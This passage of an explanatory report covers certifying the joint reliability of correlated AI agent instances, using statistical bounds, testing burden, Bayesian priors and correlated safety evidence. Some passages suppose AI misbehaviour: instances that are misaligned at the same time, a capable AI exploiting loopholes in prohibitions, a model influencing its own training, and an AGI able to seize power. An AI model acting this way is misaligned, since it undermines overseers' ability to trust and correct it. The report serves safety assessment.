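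3. List the 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and consider every way of assigning probabilities to them that fits the ranges.
4. Among these, find the lowest chance that all four succeed. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that a computer solves quickly when there are only a few instances.

They applied it to four instances of one model on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks.

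| Counts used | Possible range if the counts were exact | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| Single instances and pairs | 50.8–55.7% | 24.6% |
| Groups of three as well | 52.7–53.4% | 41.2% |

The floor of 41% is well below the observed 53%, mostly because there are only 717 tasks and 14 ranges must be correct at once. Uncertainty about dependence explains very little of the difference. With exact counts for groups of three, the range would be less than one percentage point wide.

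In this example, an operator could do better by counting joint successes directly. All four instances ran on the same tasks, and 382 joint successes out of 717 give a lower limit of about 50%. The certificate is more useful when an operator has records for smaller groups but has never run the full set together. The paper recommends it as the default because nobody can tell from the records alone whether anyone ran the whole system end to end.

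The certificate still assumes that tasks are independent. Allowing for more clustering among tasks than the researchers had measured lowered the floor by at most 2.7 points. The four-instance test was also a secondary part of their study, so it demonstrates the method rather than the reliability of current models.

An operator with redundant instances instead needs an upper limit on the chance that all of them fail. The same procedure can find this limit if the operator counts failures rather than successes, but it still requires a lot of data. To certify that two instances fail together on fewer than 1 task in 36.5 million, the operator needs about 109 million tasks without a joint failure.

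### How a fitted model can mislead more as data grow

Another approach is to fit a statistical model of dependence, such as the bell-curve model of shared and private disturbances, and calculate the joint reliability from it. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using an example in which three instances each succeed on 60% of tasks and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. Both distributions in the table match those figures exactly.

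| Outcome | Bell-curve model | Another distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Exactly two succeed | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 18.5% | 0% |
| None succeeds | 20.4% | 26.5% |

If the second distribution is the true one, the fitted model overestimates the chance that all three succeed by 6.2 points and underestimates the chance that all three fail by the same amount. The underestimate matters more for a redundant design. Data on single instances and pairs can't reveal either error.

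More data make this worse. An analyst reports a lower limit by subtracting a margin for chance from the fitted value. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the margin but leaves the 6.2-point error unchanged, so with enough tasks the reported limit rises above the truth. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this 200 times for each number of tasks. A correct method should put the limit below the truth about 95% of the time.

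| Tasks | Limit correct when the bell-curve model is true | Limit correct when the other distribution is true |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The researchers' own certificate was correct in all 1,600 simulations. They chose the second distribution because it is the worst one that matches the data on pairs, so a real fleet's error would usually be smaller. The error can still be large, as in Chen's mathematics test, where the bell-curve model predicted less than half of the questions that every AI model got wrong. An operator who fits a bell-curve model should check it against groups of three or more before relying on it.

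### The testing burden

A simple formula gives the three years of failure-free work the fleet needs to show that it meets its budget. If each task fails with probability q, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 3/q. The formula assumes that tasks are independent and that their mix doesn't change.

The fleet has to be much better than its budget to have a good chance of passing. If it averages one failure every two years, it has a 22% chance of getting through three years without one, compared with 74% if it averages one every ten years. After a single failure, the operator needs 4.7 years of work in total to support the same claim.

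Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours also limits the risk across a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Nobody can show by testing that a system meets this limit. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

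Repairing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones take ever longer to find. In one set of test records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend of another program to the reliability that aviation needs. They calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

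They do make an exception for systems that act rarely, which can be practical to test if each test is very quick. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing it even to aviation's limit takes only about 16 days. AI tasks take much longer than a tenth of a second, but an operator can run many at once. A test fleet of 10,000 instances could do 109 million tasks in 109 days.

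The operator would then need 109 million different tasks. Running 1,000 instances on the same 109,000 tasks also makes 109 million runs, but if the failures come from tasks that every instance fails, those runs give no more information than one run of each task. Marking the results would also take people about nine million hours, at five minutes a task. An AI grader is faster, but it may overlook the same failures as the fleet.

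*IEC 61508* is the safety standard that includes the beta-factor model. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Operators may also stop testing as soon as the results look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a certificate that remains valid whenever the operator stops. It works like a series of bets. The operator starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on success before each task, at odds that would be fair if the fleet only just missed its target. If the fleet's success rate never rises above that level, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so reaching $20 is good evidence that the fleet has done better.

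For the fleet's budget, with the largest possible bets, the money reaches $20 after the same 109 million successes, but a single failure wipes out almost all of it. With bets half that size, the test takes six years if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 17 months.

A certificate of this kind doesn't expire when performance falls. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their software with a simulated system that earned the certificate after 14 tasks and then failed 340 times in a row. The certificate stayed in force, as the mathematics requires, because it shows only that the system was good enough at some point. An operator therefore needs a separate rule for withdrawing approval.

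### Using earlier evidence

The testing burden falls if the assessor has good reasons to trust the system before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini work this out with Bayes' theorem. They begin with an assessor who knows nothing in advance. After a failure-free period t₀, this assessor should give a further failure-free period t the probability

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After a failure-free period, the fleet therefore has an even chance of getting through another period of the same length without a failure. After three failure-free years, it has a 75% chance of getting through the next year without one. The assessor would have to wait for 19 failure-free years before that chance reached 95%.

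A developer's good record adds only limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. If n earlier products all met their targets and the assessor started with no knowledge of the developer's success rate, the probability that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Combining a good record with a long test helps, but they don't expect a dramatic improvement.

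A more favourable result requires a stronger starting belief. Suppose the assessor already has some confidence that the fleet averages at most one failure in ten years. To be cautious, the assessor assigns all the remaining probability to a rate just above one failure a year, where a failure-free test reduces it least.

| Confidence before the test that the fleet averages at most 0.1 failures a year | Failure-free time needed for 95% confidence in at most one a year |
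|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 years |
| 80% | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 10 months |

This is much faster than three years, but it depends heavily on the starting belief. Ten failure-free months alone would support only a claim of about 3.6 failures a year or fewer. Littlewood and Strigini insist that such beliefs need a scientific basis. The previous version's good record is a weak basis if the new version has different weights.

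Later work on this problem, listed in City Research Online (the repository of City, University of London), includes a 2020 paper on assessing autonomous vehicles from their operation and another on systems that engineers believe are better than the ones they replace. A fleet operator faces this replacement problem at every model update.

### Specifications and fault tolerance

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who once worked at an engineering firm, asks how far these methods can go in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). He was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI safety researchers to adopt other engineers' practices and write detailed specifications. Byrnes describes those practices roughly like this:

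- Engineers know exactly what the system should do in every situation that matters.
- They know the conditions in which it must work.
- They understand how its parts produce its performance, well enough to predict the results of tests.
- They compare many measurements with those predictions, to find out what they have overlooked.

Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His example is an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. It would be valuable because it would do things nobody had thought of, so nobody could list the right actions beforehand. Yet he doesn't dismiss the methods. An AGI that could seize power would have to behave well the first time it had the chance, and he thinks engineers can achieve that only if they understand it similarly deeply, which they don't yet.

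One commenter suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrower tasks. Byrnes replies that a car may be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. He agrees that language models can become reliable in a known situation, but says they are much less robust, meaning they often fail when the situation changes.

In a fleet, a change in conditions acts like a hidden trigger because it reaches every instance at once. If unfamiliar conditions made the example's instances fail on 90% of tasks on one day a year, that day would produce 90,000 failures, about 25 times as many as the rest of the year combined.

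Byrnes's argument is strongest for open-ended work. It is weaker for a fleet that handles refunds, because the operator can specify the right customer, the right amount and the required authorisation, and can send unfamiliar requests to a person. A change in conditions then causes only a delay, as long as something other than the instances' own judgement detects the change.

Another commenter suggests specifying only the outcomes to avoid and the situations that could lead to them. Byrnes, anticipating a version of this idea, expects a capable AI to find loopholes if it follows the letter of a list of prohibitions. If it follows their spirit, he argues, the list needn't be long. This objection is weaker when a separate program enforces the rule, as with a payment limit.

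A commenter who has built reliable distributed computer systems is more hopeful about redundancy. The commenter says engineers can use methods for building reliable systems from unreliable parts if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre are aligned (pursuing the aims people intended), or if all of them are aligned 99.9% of the time. The commenter treats these two cases together, but they can have very different consequences.

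| What 99.9% means for 1,000 instances | Chance that a majority of three is misaligned |
|---|---|
| One instance is always misaligned and the others never are | 0 |
| Each is misaligned 0.1% of the time, independently | 3 in a million |
| All are misaligned together 0.1% of the time | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last case, voting doesn't help, and for nearly nine hours a year there is no aligned instance to raise the alarm. This case tends to result from training or a shared event, while the others tend to result from one instance's memory or task. The commenter's proposal therefore depends on how often instances are misaligned at the same time, which a count of aligned instances at one moment doesn't measure.

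The required level of reliability also matters. The commenter has experience raising reliability from 99% to 99.99% or even 99.999%. At 99.999%, the example fleet would still have 365 failures a year. Another commenter, who has worked on large cloud systems, warns that each improvement beyond about 99.9% requires spending far more money, and giving up far more features and speed of change, than the one before.

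### Combining correlated safety evidence

An approval usually rests on several kinds of evidence, such as tests, reviews and operating records, and these can fail together just as instances can. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe. If ten of the agents' papers all support the claim that it is safe but rest on the same doubtful assumption, the true risk is much higher than the number of papers suggests.

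Suppose an assessor starts by giving a new model a 50% chance of being unsafe, and that a sound study always passes a safe model and passes an unsafe one half the time. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the chance that the model is unsafe to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on the same wrong assumption and would pass any model. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9% after ten passes, and more studies that share the assumption can't reduce it much further. The shared assumption limits the value of extra studies in the same way that the shared fraction β limits the value of extra instances.

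According to Bowkis and colleagues, such dependence can arise because agents share weights and training data, reviewers share human biases, and researchers share methods. Checking pairs of studies isn't enough, because a group of studies can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, as in Chen's two pools of models. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't do so become unreliable at once.

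Their paper is an argument about future systems rather than a measurement, and it mainly concerns research that people find hard to judge. Refunds are much easier to check, but the operator of a refund fleet could make the same mistake if one model wrote the test tasks, graded the results and reviewed the report.

Relying on a few decisive studies would simplify the dependence between pieces of evidence, but the assessor would then have to trust whoever chose the studies. Bowkis and colleagues also point to Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of these dependencies. An operator can start by listing the model, grader, tasks and assumptions behind each piece of evidence, then ask how much of the evidence would remain if any one of them were wrong.

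If most of the evidence depends on one AI grader, the operator should test that grader on known failures, since a random sample of tasks may contain no failures.
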